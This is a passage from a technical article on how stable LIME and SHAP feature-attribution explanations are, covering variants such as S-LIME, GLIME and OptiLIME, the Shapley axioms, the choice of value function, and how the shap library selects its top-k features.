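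The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the scores instead. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for each feature's score in each run and counts how often a feature's intervals overlap across runs. This is a lenient test because noisier scores have wider intervals. Two accurate 95% intervals of equal width for the same quantity overlap more than 99% of the time, however wide they are, so a high CSI does not show that the scores are close together. The paper also warns that LIME can be stable and still give explanations that are far from the model.

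### S-LIME: testing each choice

Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 features. They trained a random forest of 500 trees and explained its prediction for one test case 100 times, using 1,000 samples and selecting the top five features with lasso. Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations.

Their remedy, S-LIME, checks each step of the lasso path. Before a feature enters, S-LIME compares the two best candidates and accepts the leader only if

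ĉ1 − ĉ2 > Zα·√(2s²/n)

Here ĉ1 and ĉ2 measure how strongly each candidate is associated with the part of the output not yet explained, s² is the variance of the difference between them for a single sample, and n is the number of samples. Zα depends on the confidence level and is 1.645 for 95%. The 2 is there because we are testing whether a second, equally noisy sample would give the same order.

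If the test fails, S-LIME estimates how many samples would be enough and starts again. The new sample size is n·(Zα/Z)², where Z is the observed difference divided by √(2s²/n). With n = 1,000, the new size is about 4,200 if Z = 0.8 and about 270,000 if Z = 0.1, so S-LIME needs a cap. Once it reaches the cap, it completes the list without further tests.

Zhou and colleagues ran both methods 20 times on the cancer case and on patients from a sepsis dataset. The sepsis model was a recurrent neural network whose input was 25 measurements over 24 hours, or 600 features. The table gives the average Jaccard index between runs for the cancer case and one of the sepsis patients. S-LIME could draw up to 10,000 samples for cancer and 100,000 for sepsis.

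| Features compared | LIME, cancer | S-LIME, cancer | LIME, sepsis | S-LIME, sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| Top 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| Top 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

Every LIME run on the cancer data selected the same first two features, but their order varied. The index of 0.61 for the top feature means that one of them came first in 15 runs and the other in 5. On the sepsis case, two LIME lists of five features shared about two. S-LIME is much more stable in both cases, but its fifth cancer feature still varied. It gave two different lists, and the index of 0.85 corresponds to one list appearing in 14 runs and the other in 6.

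In the running model, S-LIME would add samples up to its cap and then choose between features 2 and 3 by chance. It also leaves the kernel width to the user, so it can make a poorly fitting explanation reproducible. Zhou and colleagues note that S-LIME's test suits forward selection as well as the lasso. The library uses forward selection by default for k up to 6.

### GLIME: changing the sampling

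Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, attribute the instability to tiny weights and the ridge penalty. They use the kernel formula from the original LIME paper with a width of 0.25, and use the number of removed patches as the squared distance. For an image with 20 patches, a mask that removes one patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a mask that removes half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. With weights this small, the penalty outweighs the fitting errors and pushes the scores towards zero.

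GLIME-Binomial, a variant of LIME, builds the weights into the sampling by keeping each feature with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), and it gives all samples equal weight. It converges to the same scores as LIME but samples masks near the instance more often. On 100 ImageNet images, LIME's top 20 patches had an average Jaccard index of about 0.4 between random seeds, even with more than 2,000 samples. GLIME-Binomial was stable with 200 to 400 samples.

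The paper also proves sample sizes that are sufficient for an error below ε with probability 1 − δ. Up to constants and a shared factor of log(4d/δ)/ε², they are

LIME: d⁹·2^(8d)·exp(8/σ²)

GLIME-Binomial: d⁵·exp(4/σ²)

For 20 patches and a width of 1, the bound for LIME is about 10⁵⁵ times larger. Both bounds are only upper limits on the number of samples needed, so LIME does not necessarily need that many more. An image with 20 patches has only about a million possible masks.

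The weights in this analysis also differ from the library's, which are about 0.50 for a mask that removes half the patches, so the index of 0.4 may not apply to the library's default settings. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) found much better agreement across ten runs on each of 100 images. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree, averaged 0.889 for the ten patches with the largest mean scores. This measures how consistently the runs ranked those ten patches, but it does not show whether every run would have selected them.

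The new sampling helps little when the weights are already fairly even. In the running model at the default width, the estimated lead of feature 1 over feature 2 has a standard deviation of 0.051 under binomial sampling with 5,000 samples, compared with 0.049 under ordinary LIME. Features 2 and 3 still tie because the new sampling does not change the limit.

A second variant, GLIME-Gauss, adds normally distributed noise to the instance and needs no reference image. It was also stable with 200 to 400 samples and fitted the model better near the instance. But it approximates the model over a different set of inputs, so its top features can differ from LIME's even with unlimited samples.

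### OptiLIME: choosing the width

*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) lets the user choose how much fit to trade for stability. The user sets a target R², such as 0.9, and OptiLIME searches for the largest kernel width that reaches it, because wider kernels tended to give more stable scores in the paper's experiments. Visani et al. tested it on a survival model trained on 79 features of health data from 14,407 people. Explaining the predictions for two people took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop.

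They also argue against the ridge penalty, which is normally used to handle noisy data. LIME's data are the model's own outputs, which contain no noise, and at small widths the penalty only distorts the scores.

OptiLIME replaces the choice of width with a choice of target R², which can determine which features are listed. In the running model with all three features in the fit, a target of 0.8 gives a width of about 1.45. Feature 1 then ranks first, and features 2 and 3 tie for second. A target of 0.9 gives a width of about 0.63 and scores of 3, 3.88 and 3.88 for features 1, 2 and 3. The top-two list is then stable, but it contains features 2 and 3 and omits feature 1.

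A surrogate limited to a few features may also be unable to reach the target R². If it can use only two of the three features, its R² stays below 0.85 at every kernel width.

### Fixed seeds, deterministic variants and priors

Fixing the random seed is the easiest way to get the same list every time. A seed that selects features 1 and 2 in the running model will always select them. This does not make the scores more accurate, and the user no longer sees that another seed would have given feature 3. A fixed seed is useful for an audit because others can reproduce the result, but it should not count as evidence of stability.

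Instead of drawing random samples, DLIME clusters the training data and fits the surrogate to real cases near the instance. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes DLIME's explanations as deterministic and more stable than LIME's. However, the user needs access to the training data, and Zhou and colleagues point out that there may be too few cases near the instance. Another set of training cases from the same population could still produce a different list.

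Bayesian variants start from a prior belief about the scores and update it with LIME's samples. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* includes one of them, BayLIME, in its comparison, with a non-informative prior centred on zero. A strong prior would make runs agree more by pulling all of them towards the same values, whether or not those values are right. The Bayesian approach also gives an interval for each score, which is more useful. For features 2 and 3 in the running model, the intervals would overlap heavily at any sample size, so the user could see that their order is undecided.

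### Evaluations from 2026

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 instances from four tabular datasets. They gave both methods the same background data and number of samples. Their measure, k-stability, is the largest k for which the score distributions of the top k features are all clearly separated from one another. With a random forest, SHAP's k-stability was at least as high as LIME's for every instance in two datasets, and for 74% and 96% of instances in the other two. SHAP's scores hardly varied between runs in the first two datasets, so LIME could not have had a higher k-stability there.

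Conti and colleagues also tested artificial data with known feature importances. When they fitted more features into the same range of importances, k-stability fell, as one would expect when the gaps between importances are smaller.

The measure compares only the features within the top-k set, so it does not fully test whether the set is stable. In the running model with 5,000 samples, the scores of features 1 and 2 are well separated, so the top two can pass even though feature 3 would replace feature 2 in half the runs. Certifying the set would also require separating the k-th feature from the next one.

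*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) measured LIME's VSI on models that predict the outcome of a business process from the sequence of events so far. LIME was less stable on datasets with longer sequences. The correlation between VSI and average sequence length was −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. LIME's stability on one model is therefore a poor guide to its stability on another, even with the same data.

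## The axioms behind SHAP values and the choice they leave open

LIME's ranking of the three features depends on the kernel width. Lundberg and Lee instead started from properties they wanted the scores to have. Those properties determine the scores, but only after someone has decided what to use as the model's output when some features are unknown. That decision can change which features rank highest.

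### The Shapley formula

Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. If we add the features one at a time, each changes v by an amount called its marginal contribution, which can depend on the features added before it. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over all possible orders. In the running model, v(S) is the output with the features in S present and the others absent, and there are six orders.

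| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The averages add up to 8, the model's output for the instance. Feature 1 ranks first and features 2 and 3 tie for second, as they do in LIME at its default width.

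With ten features there are more than 3.6 million orders, but many of them put the same features before feature i. Grouping those orders together gives the usual formula:

φi = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. For feature 2 in the running model, only {3} and {1, 3} contribute to the sum, because feature 2 adds nothing without feature 3. It adds 5 to each of these sets, and their fractions are 1/6 and 1/3, so the score is 5/6 + 5/3 = 2.5.

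### Two lists of axioms

The formula comes from cooperative game theory, where v(S) is the payoff a team S can earn and the Shapley value divides the full team's payoff among its members. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the classical justification that the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies the following axioms.

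- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- **Symmetry:** two features with the same marginal contributions get the same score.
- **Null player:** a feature that never changes v gets a score of zero.
- **Additivity:** the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of their scores.

Lundberg and Lee used a different list.

- **Local accuracy:** the base value and the scores add up to the model's output for the instance.
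- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the instance gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same, its score does not fall.

Local accuracy is the efficiency axiom, with v(no features) as the base value φ0. Consistency is the axiom that the economist H. Peyton Young called strong monotonicity. Young proved in 1985 that efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity uniquely determine the Shapley value, so the null-player and additivity axioms follow from these three.

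Missingness, unlike the null-player axiom, applies only to features absent from the instance. If a spam filter has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and an email contains 80 of them, missingness gives the other 9,920 a score of zero. A word that appears in the email but that the filter ignores is a null feature, and missingness places no condition on its score. In the running model the instance has all three features, so missingness holds whatever the scores are.

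Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, shows that symmetry, missingness and local accuracy contradict each other if symmetry also covers absent features. Suppose two features have equal marginal contributions, but only one is in the instance. Missingness gives the absent feature a score of zero, and symmetry then gives the present one zero as well, so the scores cannot account for the output as local accuracy requires. Applying symmetry and consistency only to present features resolves the contradiction. The formula printed in the 2017 paper needs the same correction, because it counts absent features in its denominators. In one example with two present features, its scores add up to 1 instead of 2.

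### Why symmetry has to be on the list

Lundberg and Lee's first theorem states that only one additive explanation satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They left out symmetry because they wrongly believed that consistency implied it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample using the product of three features. Its method adds the features in one fixed order and scores each by its marginal contribution in that order. This satisfies all three properties, but the last feature gets a score of 1 and the others get 0, while the Shapley values are 1/3 each.

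An online note, *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, proves that any weighted average over the orders works equally well. In the running model, suppose the orders with feature 3 before feature 2 have total weight w. Features 1, 2 and 3 then score 3, 5w and 5(1 − w). Any w above 0.5 puts feature 2 in the top two, and any w below 0.5 puts feature 3 there. The symmetry axiom forces w to be 0.5, which produces the tie between them.

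The note leaves open whether every solution is a weighted average of this kind, but a simple counterexample shows that some are not. If we add 1 to feature 1's Shapley value and subtract 1 from feature 2's in every explanation, the total stays the same, and consistency still holds because the adjustment never varies. But feature 1 now scores 1 when the model ignores it, while any weighted average over orders would give it 0.

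The error does not affect SHAP's scores, which satisfy symmetry, and van Batenburg proves the theorem with that axiom restored. The error matters to anyone with a reason to weight the orders unequally. In the note's invented example, an analyst estimates the chance that a health worker has COVID-19. Learning of a fever before the swab result raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.20, but learning of it after a positive swab raises the estimate only from 0.96 to 0.99. Clinics usually check for fever before taking a swab, so averaging over all orders understates what the fever check contributes in practice. A related proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, allows only orders in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

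### Why the axioms leave one set of scores

The running model already has the form that the classical proof needs. It is the sum of two pieces, 3·z1 and 5·z2·z3, each of which is nonzero only when all of its features are present. In 5·z2·z3, feature 1 is null and scores zero. Features 2 and 3 are symmetric, so they score the same, and efficiency makes their scores add up to 5, so each gets 2.5. In 3·z1, feature 1 gets 3 and the others get zero. Additivity combines these into total scores of 3, 2.5 and 2.5. Once we subtract the base value, any value function is a sum of such pieces in exactly one way, so the same steps determine the scores for every model.

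Young's axioms lead to the same result without additivity. Strong monotonicity makes a feature's score depend only on its marginal contributions, because if those are the same in two models, the feature's score in each must be at least as high as in the other. In a model that always outputs zero, symmetry and efficiency give every feature a score of zero. In the model 3·z1, features 2 and 3 contribute nothing, as in the zero model, so they also score zero, and efficiency gives feature 1 a score of 3. Feature 1 contributes the same in the running model as in 3·z1, so it scores 3 there too. Symmetry splits the remaining 5 equally between features 2 and 3.

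Additivity is the least intuitive of the classical axioms. Kumar and colleagues point out that adding two games has no obvious meaning, and that a game theory textbook describes the axiom as "mathematically convenient". Without it, the axioms would also allow an equal split of the output among all features that are not null. The running model's scores would then be 2.67 each, leaving no basis for choosing a top two. This rule would be useless for a linear model, where the features plainly contribute different amounts.

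But the Shapley value can be equally uninformative for a product. Suppose a model multiplies d independent features that each average zero. The expected output is zero unless every feature is known, so each feature scores f/d, where f is the model's output. A feature with a value of 1,000 gets the same score as one with a value of 0.001, so any choice of the top k is arbitrary.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people share the intuitions behind the scores. They asked online participants to divide the credit for a sickness score that was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom's Shapley value is 1, the average of adding 5 when it comes first and subtracting 3 when it comes second. In a second task, three men won a prize equal to the best of their scores, which were 5, 4 and 0, giving Shapley values of 3, 2 and 0. The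 participants' most common answers, from 30 people in one task and 52 in the other, agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. This is some evidence that people find the division fair, but both models were simple enough to work out mentally, and the study did not test whether the scores help anyone understand a large model.

### The Shapley kernel

Lundberg and Lee's second theorem connects the Shapley value to LIME's regression. Fit a linear surrogate to the outputs for all masks by weighted least squares, with no penalty Ω, and give each mask the weight

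π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where s is the number of features present in the mask and C(d, s) is the number of masks with that many. The coefficients are then the Shapley values. For the empty mask and the full mask, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both. This fixes the base value and guarantees local accuracy. Econometricians had published an equivalent result in 1988, which Lundberg and Lee found while preparing their paper.

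With three features, the six masks other than the empty and full ones each get a weight of 1/3. For the running model, the surrogate must output 0 for the empty mask and 8 for the full one. The best fit under those constraints has coefficients of 3, 2.5 and 2.5. It is off by 2.5 on each of the four masks that contain only one of features 2 and 3, and it matches the model on the rest.

With more features, the weights form a U shape. For ten features, a mask with one feature present or one feature missing has a weight of 0.1, while a mask with five present has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's weights fall steadily as features are removed. They are also finite at the instance, so the surrogate need not match the model there.

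According to Lundberg and Lee, LIME's choices violate local accuracy, consistency or both. For the running model, with all features kept, unlimited samples and no ridge penalty, LIME violates only local accuracy. Because the features vary independently, each LIME score is an average of marginal contributions with positive weights, and any such average is consistent. With a very wide kernel, LIME's scores for this model approach the SHAP values of 3, 2.5 and 2.5, but its base value approaches −1.25 instead of 0. The scores differ from SHAP's once three features interact. For f = z1·z2·z3, LIME with a very wide kernel gives each feature 1/4, while SHAP gives each 1/3.

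The theorem also requires Ω to be zero, which rules out LIME's limit on the number of features. If we keep the Shapley kernel but allow the surrogate only features 1 and 2, their coefficients become 4.25 and 3.75. They still add up to 8, but neither is a Shapley value.

### What the output is when features are unknown

The uniqueness theorem takes v as given. For the running model we could read v off the table of masks, because the reference input had every feature absent. For a real model, someone has to define it, and three definitions are common:

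- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]
- **Interventional:** v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]
- **Single reference:** v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest)

Here x is the instance, X is a random input from the data, r is a fixed reference input, and "rest" stands for the features outside S. Suppose we know a loan applicant's income but not their debt. The conditional version averages the model's output over people with the same income. The interventional version combines the applicant's income with the debts of everyone in the background data, whatever those people earn. The single-reference version uses the debt in r. Papers also call the conditional version "observational" and the interventional version "marginal".

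Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version, which is hard to compute, and then simplified it with two assumptions. The first is that the features are independent, so knowing some of them reveals nothing about the others and the conditional average equals the interventional one. The second is that the model is also linear, so the average output equals the output at the average input and the unknown features can take their mean values. Either assumption can fail. For example, f = x² is not linear, and if x is equally likely to be −1 or 1, the average output is 1 but the output at the average input is 0. Kernel SHAP, the paper's general-purpose algorithm, makes the first assumption, so it computes interventional scores even though the definition is conditional.

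Even the interventional version has variants. Sundararajan and Najmi consider f = x1·x2 when half the data rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). Averaging f over whole rows gives a base value of 0.5. Drawing each feature separately gives 0.25, because it also creates the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Since f(1, 1) = 1, the scores for the instance (1, 1) add up to 0.5 with whole rows and 0.75 with separate draws.

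In the running model, the top two features change if we replace the all-absent reference with background data in which each feature is independently present half the time. Feature 1 then scores 1.5, because its average contribution of 1.5 is already in the base value. Features 2 and 3 each score 1.875, which is half the difference between the pair's contribution of 5 in the instance and its average contribution of 1.25. Feature 1 falls from first place to last, although the model and the instance are the same and both sets of scores satisfy every axiom.

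### An unused copy of a used feature

The conditional and interventional versions differ most clearly when one feature duplicates another. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a model that outputs x1 and ignores x2. In the data, x2 is always equal to x1, and both are 0 or 1 equally often. For the instance (1, 1), the value functions are:

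| Known features | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the row where x2 alone is known. Under the conditional version, if x2 is 1 then x1 must be 1 too, so the expected output rises to 1. The two features therefore have the same marginal contributions and score 0.25 each. Under the interventional version, knowing x2 doesn't change the expected output, so x1 scores 0.5 and x2 scores 0.

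Suppose the model also uses an independent feature x3, so that f = x1 + 0.4·x3, and x3 is 1 in the instance and in half the data. The score of x3 is then 0.2 under both versions. The interventional top two are x1 and x3, the features that the model uses. The conditional version selects x2 instead of x3, although the model does not use x2.

The interventional version also has a drawback, because it runs the model on inputs that never occur. To calculate v for x2 alone, it sets x2 to 1 and draws x1 from the data, which can produce the input (0, 1). This does no harm when the model outputs x1. But the model f = 11·x1 − 10·x2 makes the same prediction on every input in the data, and its interventional scores are 5.5 and −5. Its conditional scores are still 0.25 and 0.25, because they depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that can occur.

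### The dispute over the two versions

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that because there are many possible value functions, the uniqueness result gives no reason to choose any particular scores. They also object to the conditional value function. The null-player axiom holds in the example above because x2 changes the conditional v, but users care whether x2 changes the model f. In a fairness audit, a model that ignores a protected attribute could appear to use it.

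Sundararajan and Najmi also found a practical problem with estimating conditional averages directly from the training data. If each of the instance's feature values is unique in that data, knowing any one of them leaves only one matching row. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so all the features score the same after averaging over all orders. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, they trained a linear model that used three of ten features. The conditional scores were nonzero for the other seven, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made all ten scores identical. Averaging over similar rows instead of identical ones avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

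Their alternative is the single-reference version, which they call Baseline Shapley. They prove that it is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms about the model itself. The axioms include linearity, symmetry and a zero score for unused features. They also require that changing a feature's units leave the scores unchanged, and that raising a feature's value never lower its score if the model's output increases with that feature. The user still has to choose the reference input. Replacing one of the axioms with another singles out integrated gradients, the method that adds up gradients along a path. For f = (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, and integrated gradients gives 180 and 36.

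Janzing and colleagues use a causal argument to reach a similar conclusion about the conditional version. A model's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding quantities are related in the world. To find the effect of setting one input, we should therefore set it and leave the others at their usual distribution, as the interventional version does. On this view, Kernel SHAP's approximation is more correct than the definition it approximates, and researchers who replace it with better conditional estimates make SHAP worse. The argument covers only the effect of editing the program's input, not what happens when an applicant raises their income and their debts change as a result.

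The two papers disagree about symmetry. Suppose f = x1 + x2, where each feature is independently 1 or 2. If x1 is 2 with probability p and x2 is 2 with probability q, the scores for the instance (2, 2) are 1 − p and 1 − q under either version. Sundararajan and Najmi count unequal scores here as a failure of symmetry because the model treats the features alike. Janzing and colleagues see no problem, since a rarer value explains more of the output's difference from the average. Their answer fits what the scores measure, but someone who reads a top-k list as a description of the model alone could be misled.

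Kumar and colleagues find serious faults in both versions. The conditional version requires a model of how the features depend on each other, in principle for each of the 2^d subsets of features, and its scores change when the analyst adds a redundant feature. The interventional version relies on the model's outputs for inputs unlike its training data. If a dataset includes x1, x2 and their product, changing one of them while holding the others fixed nearly always produces an impossible input. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack that exploits this, using models built to discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so that the explanations made the models look fair.

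*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which Lundberg and Lee co-wrote, argues that the choice depends on the purpose. In its lending example, a logistic regression was trained to predict defaults on a large set of peer-to-peer loans. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The test nearly guarantees this, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from its average, which is exactly what setting it to the average removes. The result still confirms that the conditional ranking directs applicants to features that the model does not use.

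For scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues used gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking, because it gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had left out. The interventional ranking also improved when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional scores took six hours. In a third example, a model of mortality that did not use body mass index, the conditional scores still gave the index some importance. This can help an auditor who suspects that a model reconstructs an excluded attribute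 from other features, although simpler correlation checks can help with this too.

The debate remains unresolved. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* objects to splicing data points together, as the interventional version does. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values and When to Use Them* (2023) repeats an argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *InstaSHAP* (2025) adds that the interventional and single-reference versions overemphasise a model's algebraic form, as they do for 11·x1 − 10·x2. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional scores, warns that interventional scores can mislead when features are highly dependent. These are good reasons to want explanations of how a model behaves on realistic inputs, but they do not answer the complaint that the conditional version can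 select a feature the model ignores.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option, in which setting a feature also changes the features it causes. In the example with the copied feature, x2 scores zero if x1 causes x2, because setting x2 does not affect x1. If x2 causes x1, both score 0.25. The method can therefore credit a feature the model never uses, but only if that feature influences one the model does use. The analyst has to know the direction of the causal link and cannot infer it from the data in this example.

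*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and sets the interventional one aside. That may be true of research on estimating conditional scores, but not of Kernel SHAP as Lundberg and Lee published it. Sarpong and Commey treat the value function as an assumption to report alongside the scores. They note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in real data. A reader of a list labelled only "SHAP" cannot tell whether the model uses every feature on it.

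## How SHAP scores become a list of k features

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that Kernel SHAP, as defined, cannot limit the number of nonzero scores to k, because every feature receives a Shapley value. Software has to add the limit. Most programs calculate all the scores and then display the k largest. The `shap` Python library's version of Kernel SHAP can instead choose k features during the calculation and set the other scores to zero, which changes the scores of the features it keeps. Since March 2025 it has done this by default, with k = 10.

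### Cutting a finished list

The SHAP library has several explainers. Tree SHAP handles models built from decision trees, and others handle linear models, neural networks or any type of model. All except Kernel SHAP score every feature, and the plotting functions then shorten the list.

For a single prediction, the usual displays are a waterfall plot and a bar plot. Both rank features by absolute score, and both have a default `max_display` of 10. This limit applies to rows, and if a model has more than ten features, the last row combines those that don't fit, so the default list has k = 9. SHAP's *waterfall plot* gives an example with a 12-feature model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The plot shows nine features and combines the other three in the tenth row.

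The combined row adds up the hidden scores with their signs. The first run in the invented credit example had scores of 0.40, −0.35, 0.20, 0.15 and −0.05. With `max_display` set to 4, the waterfall plot shows the first three and a row for "2 other features" with a value of 0.10. The rows add up to 0.35, so the plot preserves local accuracy. But if the hidden scores had been 0.15 and −0.15, the last row would show zero, although both features affected the prediction. The combined row can also have the largest value in the plot and still appear at the bottom. For example, with 100 features, 91 hidden scores of 0.01 add up to 0.91.

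Other plots summarise many predictions at once. The beeswarm plot draws a dot for each instance's score on each feature, and the bar plot can show averages. The defaults differ in what they rank:

| Plot | Ranks features by | Last row contains |
|---|---|---|
| Waterfall, one instance | Absolute score | Sum of the hidden scores |
| Bar, one instance | Absolute score | Sum of the hidden scores |
| Bar, many instances | Mean absolute score | Sum of the hidden means |
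| Beeswarm, many instances | Mean absolute score | Sum of the hidden scores for each instance |

According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.47.0 made the last row of the beeswarm plot optional.

None of these plots ranks by signed score by default. The bar plot's `order` argument accepts another ranking, but the waterfall plot has no such argument. A lender who needs the factors that counted most against an applicant therefore has to sort the scores separately. A default waterfall plot can omit some of these factors because large scores in the applicant's favour take up rows.

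### Averages over a dataset

A ranking by mean absolute score can differ from the ranking for an individual applicant. Suppose one feature scores 0.05 for every applicant, while bankruptcy scores 1.0 for the 3% of applicants who have been bankrupt and zero for everyone else. Bankruptcy has a mean absolute score of 0.03, so it ranks below the first feature, even though its score is 20 times as large for the applicants it affects. According to an older copy of SHAP's beeswarm guide, the default order favours broad average impact over rare, large effects. Ranking by maximum absolute score would put bankruptcy first, but a single unusual applicant could then determine a feature's rank.

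Given several instances, the R function `sv_waterfall` averages each feature's signed scores, keeps the features whose averages are largest in absolute value, and combines the rest. If a feature scores 0.3 for one applicant and −0.3 for another, its average is zero and the function leaves it off the list. The bar plot in `shap` might rank the same feature first, because it uses the mean absolute score, which is 0.3.

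People also use these averages to decide which features to remove from a model. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) warns that a feature's average can be zero over the real data even though the model depends on that feature. It proposes averaging instead over a copy of the data with each column shuffled separately.

The choice of ten rows has little justification. *CLE-SH* (2024) observes that analysts usually show 10 or 20 features without validating the number, and offers software that uses statistical tests to compare the average absolute scores of neighbouring features in the ranking. By default, the software looks for a cut-off between 10 and 20 features, so the conventional numbers still set the limits. With enough instances, even a tiny difference between two averages is statistically significant, so a significant difference doesn't imply that the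 features below the cut-off are unimportant.

### How ten features became Kernel SHAP's default

In the library, the class `KernelExplainer` runs Kernel SHAP's regression, and its `l1_reg` option controls feature selection. SHAP's documentation lists these settings:

- `num_features(k)` keeps a fixed number of features.
- `aic` and `bic` let an information criterion choose the number. Each criterion rewards a close fit and charges for every feature kept. AIC charges 2 per feature and BIC charges the logarithm of the number of rows in the regression, so BIC usually keeps fewer.
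- A number sets the strength of a lasso penalty directly.
- `auto`, the former default, uses AIC if the sample covers less than 20% of the possible masks, and otherwise keeps every feature.

Version 0.28.0, released in January 2019, added the fixed-number option and deprecated `auto` "in favor of eventually defaulting to" ten features, but users saw a warning that the default would change in the next version, 0.29. The warning still appears in a tutorial from Contextual AI, an explanation toolkit. Version 0.29 came out in May 2019 with the old default, and the change arrived almost six years later, in version 0.47.0 of March 5, 2025. The documentation for `KernelExplainer` records the change, but the release notes for 0.47.0 don't mention it.

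The number of features determines whether an upgrade changes the result. By default, the library draws 2d + 2,048 masks for d features. The empty and full masks need no sampling, which leaves 2^d − 2 to choose from.

| Features | Share of masks in the default sample | Default before 0.47.0 | Default since 0.47.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Keeps all | Keeps all |
| 11 | 100% | Keeps all | Keeps 10 |
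| 13 | 25% | Keeps all | Keeps 10 |
| 14 | 13% | AIC chooses | Keeps 10 |
| 100 | Almost none | AIC chooses | Keeps 10 |

In the row for 11 features, the library evaluates all 2,046 masks, which is enough to calculate the exact Shapley values for the chosen background data. It then removes a feature, so the scores it returns are not those values. The old rule selected features only when the sample covered few of the masks, which made sense as a protection against noise. The new default selects features even when there is no sampling noise.

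*Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) instead describes the option as a way to keep explanations interpretable and compares it to LIME's limit on the number of features. But a plot can shorten the list just as well without changing any scores.

The default affects only users who ask for `KernelExplainer` by name. The general-purpose `shap.Explainer` chooses an algorithm automatically, and the documented choices are permutation, partition, tree and linear. Published descriptions of Kernel SHAP can also mislead its users. For example, Sarpong and Commey, writing more than a year after the change, describe a regression on all the features with no selection step.

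### Choosing the features by least-angle regression

The selection code, in the library's file `_kernel.py`, first sets aside every feature whose value in the instance is the same in every background row, because replacing such a value changes nothing. These features get a score of zero and do not count towards the ten.

For the remaining features, the code builds what programmers call an augmented regression, with two equations for each mask. One asks the scores of the present features to add up to the output's rise from the base value. The other asks the scores of the absent features to add up to what is still missing from the instance's output. If a mask has s of the d features present, the first equation gets d − s times the mask's kernel weight and the second gets s times that weight. In the running model, all six masks have the same kernel weight, which we can set to 1:

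| Features present | Equation for present features | Weight | Equation for absent features | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | φ1 = 3 | 2 | φ2 + φ3 = 5 | 1 |
| 2 | φ2 = 0 | 2 | φ1 + φ3 = 8 | 1 |
| 3 | φ3 = 0 | 2 | φ1 + φ2 = 8 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | φ1 + φ2 = 3 | 1 | φ3 = 5 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | φ1 + φ3 = 3 | 1 | φ2 = 5 | 2 |
| 2, 3 | φ2 + φ3 = 5 | 1 | φ1 = 3 | 2 |

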